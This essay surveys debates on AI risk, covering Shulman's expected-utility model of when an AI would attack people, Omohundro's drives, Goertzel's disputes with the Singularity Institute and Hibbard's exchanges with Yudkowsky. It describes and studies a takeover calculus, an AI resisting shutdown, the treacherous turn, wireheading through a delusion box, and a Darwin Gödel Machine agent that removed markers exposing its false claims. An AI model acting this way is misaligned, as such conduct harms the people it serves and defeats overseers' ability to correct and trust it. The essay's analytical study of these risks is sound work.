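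For example, suppose the agent can score at most 100 in the rest of the universe without a region's resources, and 130 with them. If it doesn't care about the region, it takes them. If the region's best and worst states differ by 20 points, it still takes them. If they differ by 40, the theorem no longer determines whether it does.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit in any region, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If a region it is indifferent to contains 1101 and one it values contains 0000, it burns all four bits in the first and uses the energy to turn the second into 1111. If the agent cared about the first region too, it would still change it, either by setting the bits there to 1 or by burning them.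 Benson-Tilsen and Soares then suppose that humans live in that region and have their own wishes about its state. An agent that maximises something else would be unlikely to satisfy those wishes in either case.

They use the model to argue against several optimists. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. But a maximiser with plenty of sunlight in the asteroid belt would still collect the sunlight on Earth, unless doing so took more resources than it yielded. Others had argued that machines would find it worthwhile to cooperate and trade. In the model, they do so as long as trade brings in more resources than force.

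None of this bears on whether an AI would be a maximiser, because the model assumes that it is one. The model also assumes that the agent finds the best plan, which would require near-omniscience, and that it stands outside the universe it acts on. The second assumption makes the model poorly suited to studying self-protection, since the agent has no body or program to protect unless somebody adds a special rule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits and say that the results may have little bearing on what a particular bounded program would find. They recommend either avoiding maximisers or giving them the right goals. The obvious way to avoid them is to build an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares are wary of this because such an agent might accept a plan to build a powerful maximiser to do the work.

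### From drives to catastrophe

A drive to acquire resources leads to disaster only if taking them from people is the system's best option. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made this the central question. An AI that could fight or cooperate would compare the expected utility of each. If p is its chance of winning, it attacks when

p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(defeat) > U(cooperation).

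Suppose an AI values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If it values cooperation at 40, it attacks when it thinks its chance of winning is above 40%. If people can credibly offer it terms worth 70, it needs a chance above 70%. An AI with modest wants might value a small, secure supply of whatever it likes at 99, and would then attack only if it was almost certain to win. Shulman therefore proposed that if reliably safe AI proves infeasible, designers could still reduce the danger by building systems that people can satisfy with few resources, and by making commitments that narrow the gap in value to the AI between cooperation and successful aggression.

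Omohundro proposed similar remedies. He noted that even people without a conscience mostly behave well when society reliably punishes misbehaviour by more than they hope to gain from it. He wanted a constitution for a mixed society of humans and AIs, with property rights and with some AIs keeping others in check, since humans alone would be too weak to restrain them. In the formula, punishment lowers the value of defeat. If defeat is worth −100 instead of 0, an AI that gets 40 from cooperation attacks only when its chance of winning is above 70%.

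These measures lose their effect as p approaches 1. An AI that is certain to win compares only victory and cooperation, because it no longer risks punishment. Only its own goals could then restrain it. It would gain nothing from fighting if a small share satisfied it, but it would if it wanted to play every possible game of chess.

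## Goertzel's dispute with the Singularity Institute over whether AGI would be catastrophic

Goertzel helped edit the proceedings that carried Omohundro's paper, but he never accepted its claim that most advanced AIs would have the drives it described. This put him at odds with people he had worked with closely. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company, Novamente LLC, jointly provided OpenCog's first funding, and he became the institute's Director of Research. By his own account, OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship cooled after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. Goertzel gave up the title once the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, but he stayed on as an adviser. Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, still listed him as one in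 June 2011.

### The Scary Idea and its four premises

In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his AI project, OpenCog, and readers influenced by the institute left many comments. Some hoped that OpenCog would fail before it killed everybody. One wrote that going ahead with an AGI without being 100% sure of its safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010), the essay that IEET republished.

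Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He objected to "highly likely", but he agreed that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, as he thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction than about a hard takeoff.

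Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the idea, so he put one together from four premises that its supporters seemed to share.

| Premise | Goertzel's view in 2010 | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably be unfriendly to humans | Fairly plausible, but he was not convinced | Broad intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite |
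| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose respect for them | Doubtful | Human values have changed throughout history, take many forms and seem fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it | Possible, with unknown odds | It is very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that level will be somewhat gradual |
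| A hard takeoff from a design without a proof of Friendliness would very probably end badly | No strong opinion | The odds depend on features of the AGI that researchers have yet to identify |

Fragility is the premise he came closest to rejecting outright. He granted that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted all four.

The probability of the argument's conclusion is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so moderate doubts about each step can make the conclusion unlikely. Goertzel gave no figures and thought nobody had grounds for any, but an example shows the effect. Someone who gives a hard takeoff a 90% chance, and a bad outcome after it a 90% chance, arrives at 81%, which is "highly likely". With 30% and 50%, the result is 15%. A 15% chance of extinction would still be an extraordinary risk for a research project to take, so refuting the Scary Idea as he worded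 it did not settle whether to go ahead. For that, he also needed claims about other dangers and the harm of waiting.

His answer about fragility is the weakest of the four. Human values have survived many changes, but people with human brains and upbringings made all of those changes. The fragility premise concerns what happens when somebody copies those values into a machine and leaves something out. A reader made this point in a LessWrong thread, *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), arguing that the real difficulty was implementing roughly human values at all, and that most AGI programmers underestimated it. Goertzel's own essay supports this point, since he described human value there as nebulous, fuzzy and always shifting.

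### Why he thought provable safety was out of reach

He used that description to argue against the institute's alternative, a design that could be proved safe in advance. A proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, so he first asked what "provably" safe could mean. His best guess was that safety would follow from mathematics together with assumptions that some responsible party, perhaps most scientists or the institute, considered reasonable.

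Even then, Goertzel argued, the next revision of physics might undermine the proof, and no proof could exclude surprises such as aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before swooping down to eat it. These objections show that no guarantee would be absolute, but the same is true of the calculations behind a bridge. A proof that removed one cause of failure would still be worth having.

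His objection about the goal itself is more serious. Even if someone proved that an AGI with a certain architecture would always pursue a goal G, somebody would still have to write down "safe for humans" as G. Goertzel thought this might be infeasible, because people understand their values mostly through practice, empathy and memories of particular events. In his view, an AGI would learn those values best by living among people, and the results of that kind of teaching are hard to guarantee.

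Yudkowsky had also concluded that programmers could not write the goal down, so he designed AIs that would learn it. A theorem about such an AI would have to cover how it learned the goal. Goertzel considered Yudkowsky's latest method for this, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, incredibly infeasible, so he did not think it helped. He added that his own GOLEM came closer to a provably Friendly design than anything the institute had made public, though it was far too inefficient to build.

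### Studying early systems instead

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Theory and experiment would develop together, as in other sciences. Once there was a solid theory, humanity would collectively decide what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pausing AGI development, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check.

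The plan depends on Goertzel's view of takeoff. If an artificial toddler could suddenly rewrite itself into something unstoppable, there might be no chance to run a second experiment. Goertzel recognised that this was why the institute's supporters rejected the plan, and replied only that he did not believe the Scary Idea.

He also argued that delaying AGI would do harm. Many people die every day, and he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases and help control other technologies that humans might not manage unaided. In reply to the Holocaust comment, he said that anyone who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was killing his grandmother. In any case, he thought nobody would voluntarily stop technological progress.

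### Coherent Aggregated Volition

Seven months before the essay, Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, had divided the problem of beneficial AGI into designing an architecture that pursues its goals rationally, designing a goal system that keeps the spirit of those goals while the AGI rewrites itself, and choosing goals worth pursuing. He thought OpenCog had a high chance of supplying the architecture, and he considered the stability of goal systems the main open question. He also offered a replacement for Yudkowsky's proposal for choosing the goals.

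Goertzel objected to extrapolating what somebody would want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve, but a Fred who had outgrown his hatred would be horrified by the decision, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Goertzel rewrote the story so that Fred has decided to marry Susie. The AI finds, deep in Fred's mind, that she reminds him of his mother and that a more developed Fred would be disgusted by the attraction. By the same reasoning, Fred does not really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that told him such things about himself and then imposed them on him.

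Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) starts from the goals and beliefs that people actually have. Goertzel grouped them together in what he called a "gobs", short for goal and belief set, because the meaning of a goal usually depends on beliefs. Given a population of people with different sets, the method searches for a single set that does as well as possible on four criteria:

- logical consistency;
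- compactness, meaning that a short description can express it;
- average similarity to the sets that people in the population hold;
- the amount of evidence for its beliefs.

Simple averaging is not enough. For example, three people in a town disagree about a factory, and each has a consistent view.

| | The factory should stay open | The factory poisons the river | The river must be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
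| Ann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dev | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority view contradicts itself. The consistent sets of answers closest to the population's are the three people's own, and they tie because each differs from the other two by a total of four answers. If tests of the water show that the factory poisons the river, that counts against Carla's set. The choice between Ann's and Dev's then depends on how the designer weights the criteria, or on which set is more compact.

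The designer's choice of average also affects the result. Suppose one candidate set agrees exactly with two people and differs from a third in 3 answers, while another differs from them in 1, 1 and 2. Adding up the differences favours the first candidate, with a total of 3 against 4. Adding up their squares favours the second, with 6 against 9. Goertzel listed the kind of average among the method's free parameters and considered this freedom an advantage, since different groups could apply CAV and argue about the settings. He suspected that Yudkowsky's method would turn out to have such parameters too if anyone made it precise, in which case whether Fred "really" wanted to marry Susie might depend on a number that a programmer had chosen.

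In experiments with PLN, OpenCog's reasoning component, Goertzel had tried to repair contradictory sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time with a more consistent one. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when a consistent set existed close to the original. He admitted that this was not the same as extrapolating a person, but took it as a warning about refining a mind step by step.

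Goertzel also thought that growing past one's own illusions is part of being human. If an AI predicts that Fred will stop loving Susie and arranges the world accordingly, Fred never gets to find out for himself. CAV would instead summarise people as they are now and be updated as they changed.

The drawback is that CAV does not correct for hatred. If many people want to drive out a minority, their wish shifts the average towards that goal, and a set of goals that includes it can still be consistent. Goertzel conceded that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's method. He suggested counting only the goals that people display in a reflective frame of mind, which would exclude rage but not settled prejudice. A reader, Ed Porter, pointed out that the method also needed to consider how much each goal matters to the people who hold it, since a minority's strong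 desire should sometimes outweigh the majority's weaker one.

Goertzel did not claim that Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV) was provably Friendly, and he proposed trying it first on simple software agents. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he renamed the idea in 2012 because people kept confusing aggregation with averaging. He meant a "conceptual blend" that combines different values into something new.

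### How LessWrong's readers replied

Much of the 2010 thread concerned whether intelligence makes an agent kind. One reader argued that beyond a certain point it must, because an AGI without empathy would miss the gains from cooperating with people indefinitely. Others answered that people do not cooperate with *E. coli*. Another reader appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with others. The reply was that this principle compares trading only with leaving the other party alone. If an AGI gains 2 by trading with a person, 0 by ignoring them and 5 by turning their resources into more hardware, it does best by taking the resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares later reached the same result in their model.

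Readers also debated the institute's habit of calling disaster the "default case". One defended the phrase by arguing that untested parts of any new program nearly always have bugs, and that the part of an AGI that keeps people alive would be no exception. Another asked whether the machine could fix its own bugs, as some software tools already do. The reply was that a bug in the machine's utility function would give it no reason to fix the bug. Yudkowsky's proposal to treat goals as hypotheses was meant to solve this problem.

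Some readers were closer to Goertzel's view. One argued that too little rigour makes disaster certain, while too much lets a less careful project finish first. For example, a careful team's design might have a 40% chance of ending in disaster, and each further year of safety work might halve that figure. Each year, there might also be a 10% chance that a careless rival finishes first with a design that has an 80% chance of ending in disaster.

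| Years of safety work | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 33% |

With these invented numbers, the team should launch after two years, long before it has a proof. But the best launch time depends entirely on the numbers, and the two sides would have chosen very different ones.

Another reader questioned whether uncertainty is a reason for caution. The economist Martin Weitzman had shown that if people are unsure of their models of a disaster, the expected loss from it may be infinite. By that logic, the reader objected, people should spend everything on whichever danger they understand least, including murderous aliens. Someone else replied that the important questions were how much weight to give future generations and whether effort on this risk did more good than effort on others, and that uncertainty was a distraction.

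### The Mickey Mouse goal

From January to May 2012, Goertzel debated these questions with Muehlhauser. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), they spent much of their time discussing an imaginary superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel's working definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, so this machine could qualify as intelligent. But he thought its goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

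Muehlhauser could not see what "stupid" meant here, except that Goertzel did not share the goal. He rephrased the question without the word, asking whether a machine would change its utility function if that function gave the highest score to a universe of Mickey Mouse shapes. He thought it would not, for the reasons Omohundro had given.

Goertzel doubted that such a machine could exist. Pursuing explicit goals takes much more computation than many other intelligent processes, so a real system would leave much of its behaviour to processes that have no explicit goal and that interact with its surroundings. These might carry it away from some goals and towards others, and he had a strong intuition that it would abandon the Mickey Mouse goal. CogPrime illustrates this kind of drift, where a creaking door can draw its virtual dog away from a command. But it does not follow that a system would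 drift away from foolish goals in particular, since it might equally drift away from good ones.

Goertzel tried to define a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals based on experience. Muehlhauser had asked about a system that would refuse to revise its top-level goals, so each had a reasonable view of a different kind of system.

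Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute told a 2010 class at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, a claim he called the Scary Idea. When he asked why, she said that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she fell back on the argument that any risk of extinction called for great care. He had had the same exchange with several of her colleagues. He asked the institute to withdraw the claim, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition.

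Muehlhauser said publicly that the idea was common at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after formalising them. Goertzel said he would stop his own work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about Omohundro's drives. Goertzel thought the drives would appear only among separate AIs competing for resources, and might not appear in a "mindplex", a network of minds less distinct from one another than human minds are. Muehlhauser had never thought the argument needed competition, and he was right, because Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off whether or not it has a rival. The disagreement also affected Goertzel's AGI Nanny. Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested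 that building one would require goals that survive radical self-modification. Goertzel thought a Nanny could be far more intelligent than humans without radically rewriting itself, while Muehlhauser expected any advanced AI to want to improve itself.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel replied that what is possible in principle matters little. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world the probability of having particular goals varies greatly with the level of intelligence.

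Bostrom had suggested that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the decimals of pi than one that cared about human welfare. Goertzel thought that such a simple task needed no superintelligence, and that a machine given this goal and connected to the real world would very likely end up pursuing something less idiotic. A reader objected that people with no special desire for pi already spend years on it, proving theorems, inventing algorithms and building supercomputers. The example shows that a narrow subject can occupy a great deal of intelligence, but not that a mind would keep such a goal permanently, which Goertzel doubted.

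Goertzel made a similar complaint about convergent subgoals. Bostrom had argued that because certain subgoals serve "a wide range" of final goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Goertzel accepted that these subgoals were useful for a wide range of goals, but said this implied little about the AGIs people would actually build, whose goals might fall outside that range. Muehlhauser answered that an intelligent system makes plans to achieve its goals, and a good planner will find the useful subgoals. He added that the system would look for a way around any rules designers made against pursuing them.

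By then Goertzel objected to describing such systems in terms of optimisation at all. He argued that a dog might see a human as an "eating and mating power", which would be partly accurate but miss most of what humans do. He suspected that describing a superhuman mind as an "optimisation power" would be similarly incomplete.

A reader of the first dialogue stated the institute's argument more plainly than either participant did. According to this argument, a hard takeoff quickly makes an AI immensely powerful, and its goals become permanently fixed as it comes to understand and rewrite itself. If those goals leave out anything that people value, the results are horrible. An AI has almost no chance of arriving at human values by itself.

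Goertzel disputed the probability and timing of a takeoff. He also disputed the claim about fixed goals, and the rest of the disagreement depends heavily on that point. If an AI's goals stay open to experience and to other people's influence, its makers can leave something out at first and correct it later. If its goals become fixed, they have only one attempt to get them right. He disagreed, too, that human values would not arise by themselves, because he imagined an AGI with a roughly humanlike architecture growing up among people. Another reader suggested that the underlying difference was in how the two sides pictured an AGI. LessWrong's writers tended to think of it as a program that approximates an ideal reasoner, while Goertzel thought of it as partly a person.

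Goertzel ended the dialogue by saying that both sides had intuitions stronger than their arguments. His own reasoning supported only the claim that OpenCog might plausibly become intelligent and benevolent, though he felt much more confident than that. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's project takes either an ironclad argument or a good deal of hysteria. This describes how societies behave, but gives no reason to think the projects that go ahead are safe.

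### Goals as scaffolding

Goertzel's review article *Superintelligence* (2015) responded to Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name and to a collection of Yudkowsky's essays. Goertzel summarised their shared position in six claims. He tended to agree with four, including the claim that an AGI with human-friendly goals would probably stop pursuing them if it could modify itself freely. He partly agreed that a self-modifying superintelligence would end up with goals that had little to do with human values, and he mostly rejected the conclusion that the human race would quite likely come to an end.

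Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a capable maximiser to try to keep its goals. They feared that it would keep bad ones or fail to preserve good ones while rewriting itself. Goertzel agreed that an AGI's goals could change, but he expected it to outgrow them as part of its development, as a child becomes interested in fundamentally different things. He thought a machine that kept maximising its original goals, whatever it learned, could not develop in this way.

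Goertzel had moved some way from his earlier position. He wrote that OpenCog had specific, formal goals and was far more goal-driven than any human, but that its goals only guided it. Other processes in the system could help redefine them, and the programmers' original goals might only serve to get its intelligence started. He drew on David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", a process in which many interacting agents reach higher and higher levels of coordination with no goal set in advance. He accepted that a utility function could describe any finite system, but he compared describing humans this way to the epicycles that Ptolemy's astronomy used to account for the movements of the planets.

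Goertzel kept his 2012 position on orthogonality and compared the thesis to a result of classical thermodynamics: in principle, a person's head could spontaneously rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken devoted to the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. He argued that what matters is which goals real machines are likely to have, and that these machines will start from systems people have built and taught. This is a good reply to the argument from random minds. But Bostrom offered his thesis as a reply to people who expect intelligence alone to make a machine good, not as a forecast, and an in-principle claim is enough for that purpose.

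Goertzel also had a new argument against goal preservation. Suppose system A may create any successor, while system B may create only successors that keep its utility function. A has more options, so its descendants should win a struggle for power. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because B's successors can differ from B in everything except their goal. An agent that cares about its goal also has no reason to give its resources to a successor that doesn't share it, however powerful. But selection does not depend on what agents want, so over many generations Goertzel could be right. That outcome would hardly be reassuring for humans, since selection would favor the systems best at gaining power. Schmidhuber had used similar reasoning to conclude that efforts to ensure that all AIs are friendly were doomed.

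Goertzel thought several of Bostrom's examples counted against one way of building AGI, not against AGI in general. In one, a machine with the goal "make us smile" might paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles. Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* has a less ridiculous version, in which machines that exist to guard people from harm end up drugging them to prevent harmful thoughts. Goertzel thought an AI that absorbed values from living with people would be much less prone to such literalism than one with an explicit utility function, though he granted it could still learn the wrong lessons.

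The rest of the dispute was about strategy. Bostrom had written that an international project to build safe superintelligence might have to isolate its scientists physically from the rest of the world. Goertzel preferred open-source development, which draws on many people's insight but also lets anyone misuse the code. He guessed that terrorists and dictators would move more slowly than the wider community of developers. He acknowledged that part of the case for speed was personal. It mattered greatly to him whether a beneficial AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300, since he was unlikely to live until 2300, but it might make little difference to humanity as a whole.

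### Which of the 2010 expectations can be checked

Goertzel's prediction that nobody would voluntarily stop developing AI had held up well by 2015, when he named Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM as the companies driving it forward. Their entry also made it less likely that people would learn about AGI through OpenCog, as he had hoped. He had expected his group's finished system to be an "idiot savant childlike mind", and in 2012 he estimated that the design was about half implemented, but the complete system never ran.

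Goertzel was right that researchers could learn about machine ethics from systems far short of a hard takeoff. In 2015 he proposed using such systems to study the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine provided a small example of the kind of evidence he wanted. One of its agents raised its score by removing the markers that exposed its false claims. The experiment revealed this fault, which nobody had programmed, without causing harm.

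His suspicion that the Scary Idea would not hold up if stated rigorously is harder to judge. He considered Bostrom's book the most rigorous version yet and thought its arguments were no stronger than the institute's. Bales and other philosophers have since found gaps in the claim that advanced AIs must become maximisers, but they have not shown that disaster is unlikely. Goertzel expected a hard takeoff to come only after an AGI had obviously matched a very clever human. This is untested, but both his plan and the hope that a solid theory of AGI ethics would arrive in time depend on it.

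Goertzel has since moved back towards the question about goals that he called the main open one in March 2010. His work on metagoals in 2024 and self-repairing goals in 2026 treats the loss of a core value as a failure to be prevented, whereas the 2015 article treated an AGI's first goals as scaffolding. His proposed test of the self-repair is the kind of experiment on early systems that he called for in 2010.

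## Hibbard and Loosemore on whether a machine would follow its written goal literally

Goertzel expected an AI that had grown up among people to interpret its goals less literally than one with an explicit utility function. Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore went further, and thought that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough not to misread its goal in the ways that writers on AI risk described. Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was defending his own design, while Loosemore, at Wells College in New York State, was attacking the design he thought the risk scenarios assumed.

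### Rewarding a machine for human happiness

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected Asimov's Laws of Robotics because laws are always ambiguous and need somebody to interpret them. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to choose what a machine wants instead of limiting what it may do.

Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as basic values, so that human happiness would reward a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values. The trained recogniser would take the place of a written definition of happiness.

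Hibbard foresaw some ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he suggested modelling its values on the love of a mother, who gives most attention to the child who needs it. A machine that wanted human company might force itself on people, so he thought it should value people wanting to be with it. He also thought that giving a machine any values in its own interest would be very dangerous. He did not consider that a machine might try to survive so that it could make people happy, the kind of subgoal that Yudkowsky described in the same year.

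### The tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky raised his objection on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003. He said that a drug could satisfy such a machine's goal, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. The design would seem to work until the machine became powerful enough to replace people.

Hibbard answered the next day that this described a simple reflex, not intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions with a model of the world, and that this model would connect happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and useful work. Babies first love their mothers for warmth, milk and touch, and later for much more. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world had never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

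The example supports Yudkowsky as much as it supports Hibbard. A man who valued only the sound would have a good reason to buy the tape recorder. Hibbard knows from his model of the world that a recording is not his wife, but he also has to care about the difference, and he didn't explain what would make a machine care. He made a stronger point when he noted that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any definition of values concrete enough for a machine to use.

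The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used the 2001 article as an example of technical failure, in which code does exactly what its author wrote but not what they expected. Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that this required two contradictory assumptions, that the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy and that it was too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

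Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart. His point was that noticing a difference between two things is not the same as sorting them as somebody else would like. He gave an example in which the AI learns from 15 labelled items and later meets 18 new ones. Two rules fit everything that it learned:

| Items | Number | "Smiling human face" | "Anything with a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
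| Training: human smiles | 3 | Positive | Positive |
| Training: dogs, cats, boats and a car | 12 | Negative | Negative |
| New: human smiles | 2 | Positive | Positive |
| New: tiny smiley faces | 3 | Negative | Positive |
| New: animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | 13 | Negative | Negative |

There are 262,144 ways to sort 18 items into two groups, and the training labels alone rule out none of them. The learner settles on one because its design favours some rules over others. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the often-told story of a US Army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to detect cloudy days instead. He argued that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photographs.

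Trainers could add smiley faces, dolls and photographs to the negative examples, but only if they thought of them. Yudkowsky explained why the AI might not learn about the missing examples from experience. A young AI can't cover the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody has a reason to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can, the smiley faces it could make far outnumber people's frowns. He also argued that "The AI *is* the code," and so rejected the idea of an AI that reads its instructions and hands them back if they look wrong.

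He added in 2011 that even a perfect recogniser would leave a problem. A machine that scored only smiling human faces would turn all available matter into them. This failure comes from maximising an incomplete goal, not from misidentifying faces.

### Whether agreement with people would help

In his first reply to the draft, Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he had already given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he had proposed two parallel learning processes. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded by happiness as the first process recognises it.

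Two days later, he asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger design, with six features:

- It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as people change.
- It counts the dead as maximally unhappy.
- It gains nothing from simply raising or lowering the number of people.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models what makes each person happy in the long term.
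- It models how people affect one another's happiness.

Yudkowsky called this "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He argued that if the reward is agreement, the machine could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He didn't examine the six features one by one, although some of them block particular disasters. For example, killing unhappy people would count against the machine, but no feature stops it from changing what people say or feel.

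In his last and best answer, on 15 June, Hibbard pointed out to Yudkowsky that people agree about classifications well enough to understand one another, and that almost everyone would agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify the same way if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans. The argument depends on that condition. Somebody would have to make the opinions of real, unmanipulated people the machine's target, because intelligence would help it match the consensus but would not give it that target.

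If a machine keeps learning from people, they can correct its mistakes while it is still weak. Somebody can correct it when it wrongly classifies a doll as a happy person, for example, much as programmers could correct the AI in *Creating Friendly AI*. This protects against mistakes that come up while people can still correct the machine. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky claimed to have a full solution. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so a design that was "more likely" to be friendly was about the best anyone could do. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that, apart from a standard piece of probability theory, he couldn't think of a positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.

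### Utility defined over a model of the world

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a related failure. They argued that a reinforcement learner would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. For example, a machine rewarded for the smiles that its cameras report could feed itself pictures of smiles. Hibbard responded in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) by proposing an agent that first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions. Its designers then define utility by what happens in the model instead of by the observations themselves.

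Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gave a small example in which three hidden switches follow a pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent can observe two of the switches and earns a point whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box. With the box off, it can work out the third switch 99% of the time. With the box on, it can no longer see the two switches and is right only half the time. The agent leaves the box off because it needs accurate observations to score well.

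This solves the problem of self-deception, but not that of the smiley faces. If the designers define utility as the number of smiles in the model, an agent with a perfect model will know that it is making smiley faces and will still count them toward its utility. The designers must also describe what they value before the agent has learned its model, in terms that will match something in that model. Hibbard's example was a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) acknowledged that an agent with a bad model has worse problems than delusion, since it might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair with a pistol.

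The journal version, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), added the result that, under some usual assumptions, these agents will not choose to change their own utility functions, even badly described ones.

In 2015 Hibbard conceded that his original proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. He had also come to doubt that people could write their values down at all. He cited experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women and were then handed the photograph they had rejected. Many explained why they had preferred it.

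His new design therefore takes values from a model of people. A first system learns the model but does not act in the world. A second system acts, and chooses by asking each modelled person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, then averaging the ratings. The result depends on when the modelled person gives the rating. Suppose the machine is considering two futures for a woman named Ann:

| Future | Ann's rating as she would be then | Ann's rating as she is now |
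|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good life | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A life after surgery that makes her approve of everything | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Hibbard had the machine use the present Ann's ratings to keep it from operating on her, as it would if it used the future Ann's ratings. He no longer relied on the machine's intelligence to work out what he meant, and had begun to build his intention into the utility function. By then he was also affiliated with MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

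Hibbard chose to make the new design an expected-utility maximiser. He argued that incomplete or circular preferences don't always identify a best outcome, and that a utility function can settle conflicts between ethical rules.

### Loosemore's Maverick Nanny

In 2012 Loosemore and Goertzel published a chapter arguing that an intelligence explosion was probable. But in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) claimed that the best-known disaster scenarios were incoherent. The title refers to a computer that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Muehlhauser had described a similar machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars.

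Loosemore argued that these scenarios seem plausible only to people who imagine a particular kind of AI, which he called a Canonical Logical AI. Its symbols have readable meanings, and logical rules combine them into statements that are true to some degree. A separate component holds written goals, breaks them into subgoals and picks actions to maximise expected utility. He traced this component back to the General Problem Solver. In its simplest version, the component is a stack of written goals with one at the top.

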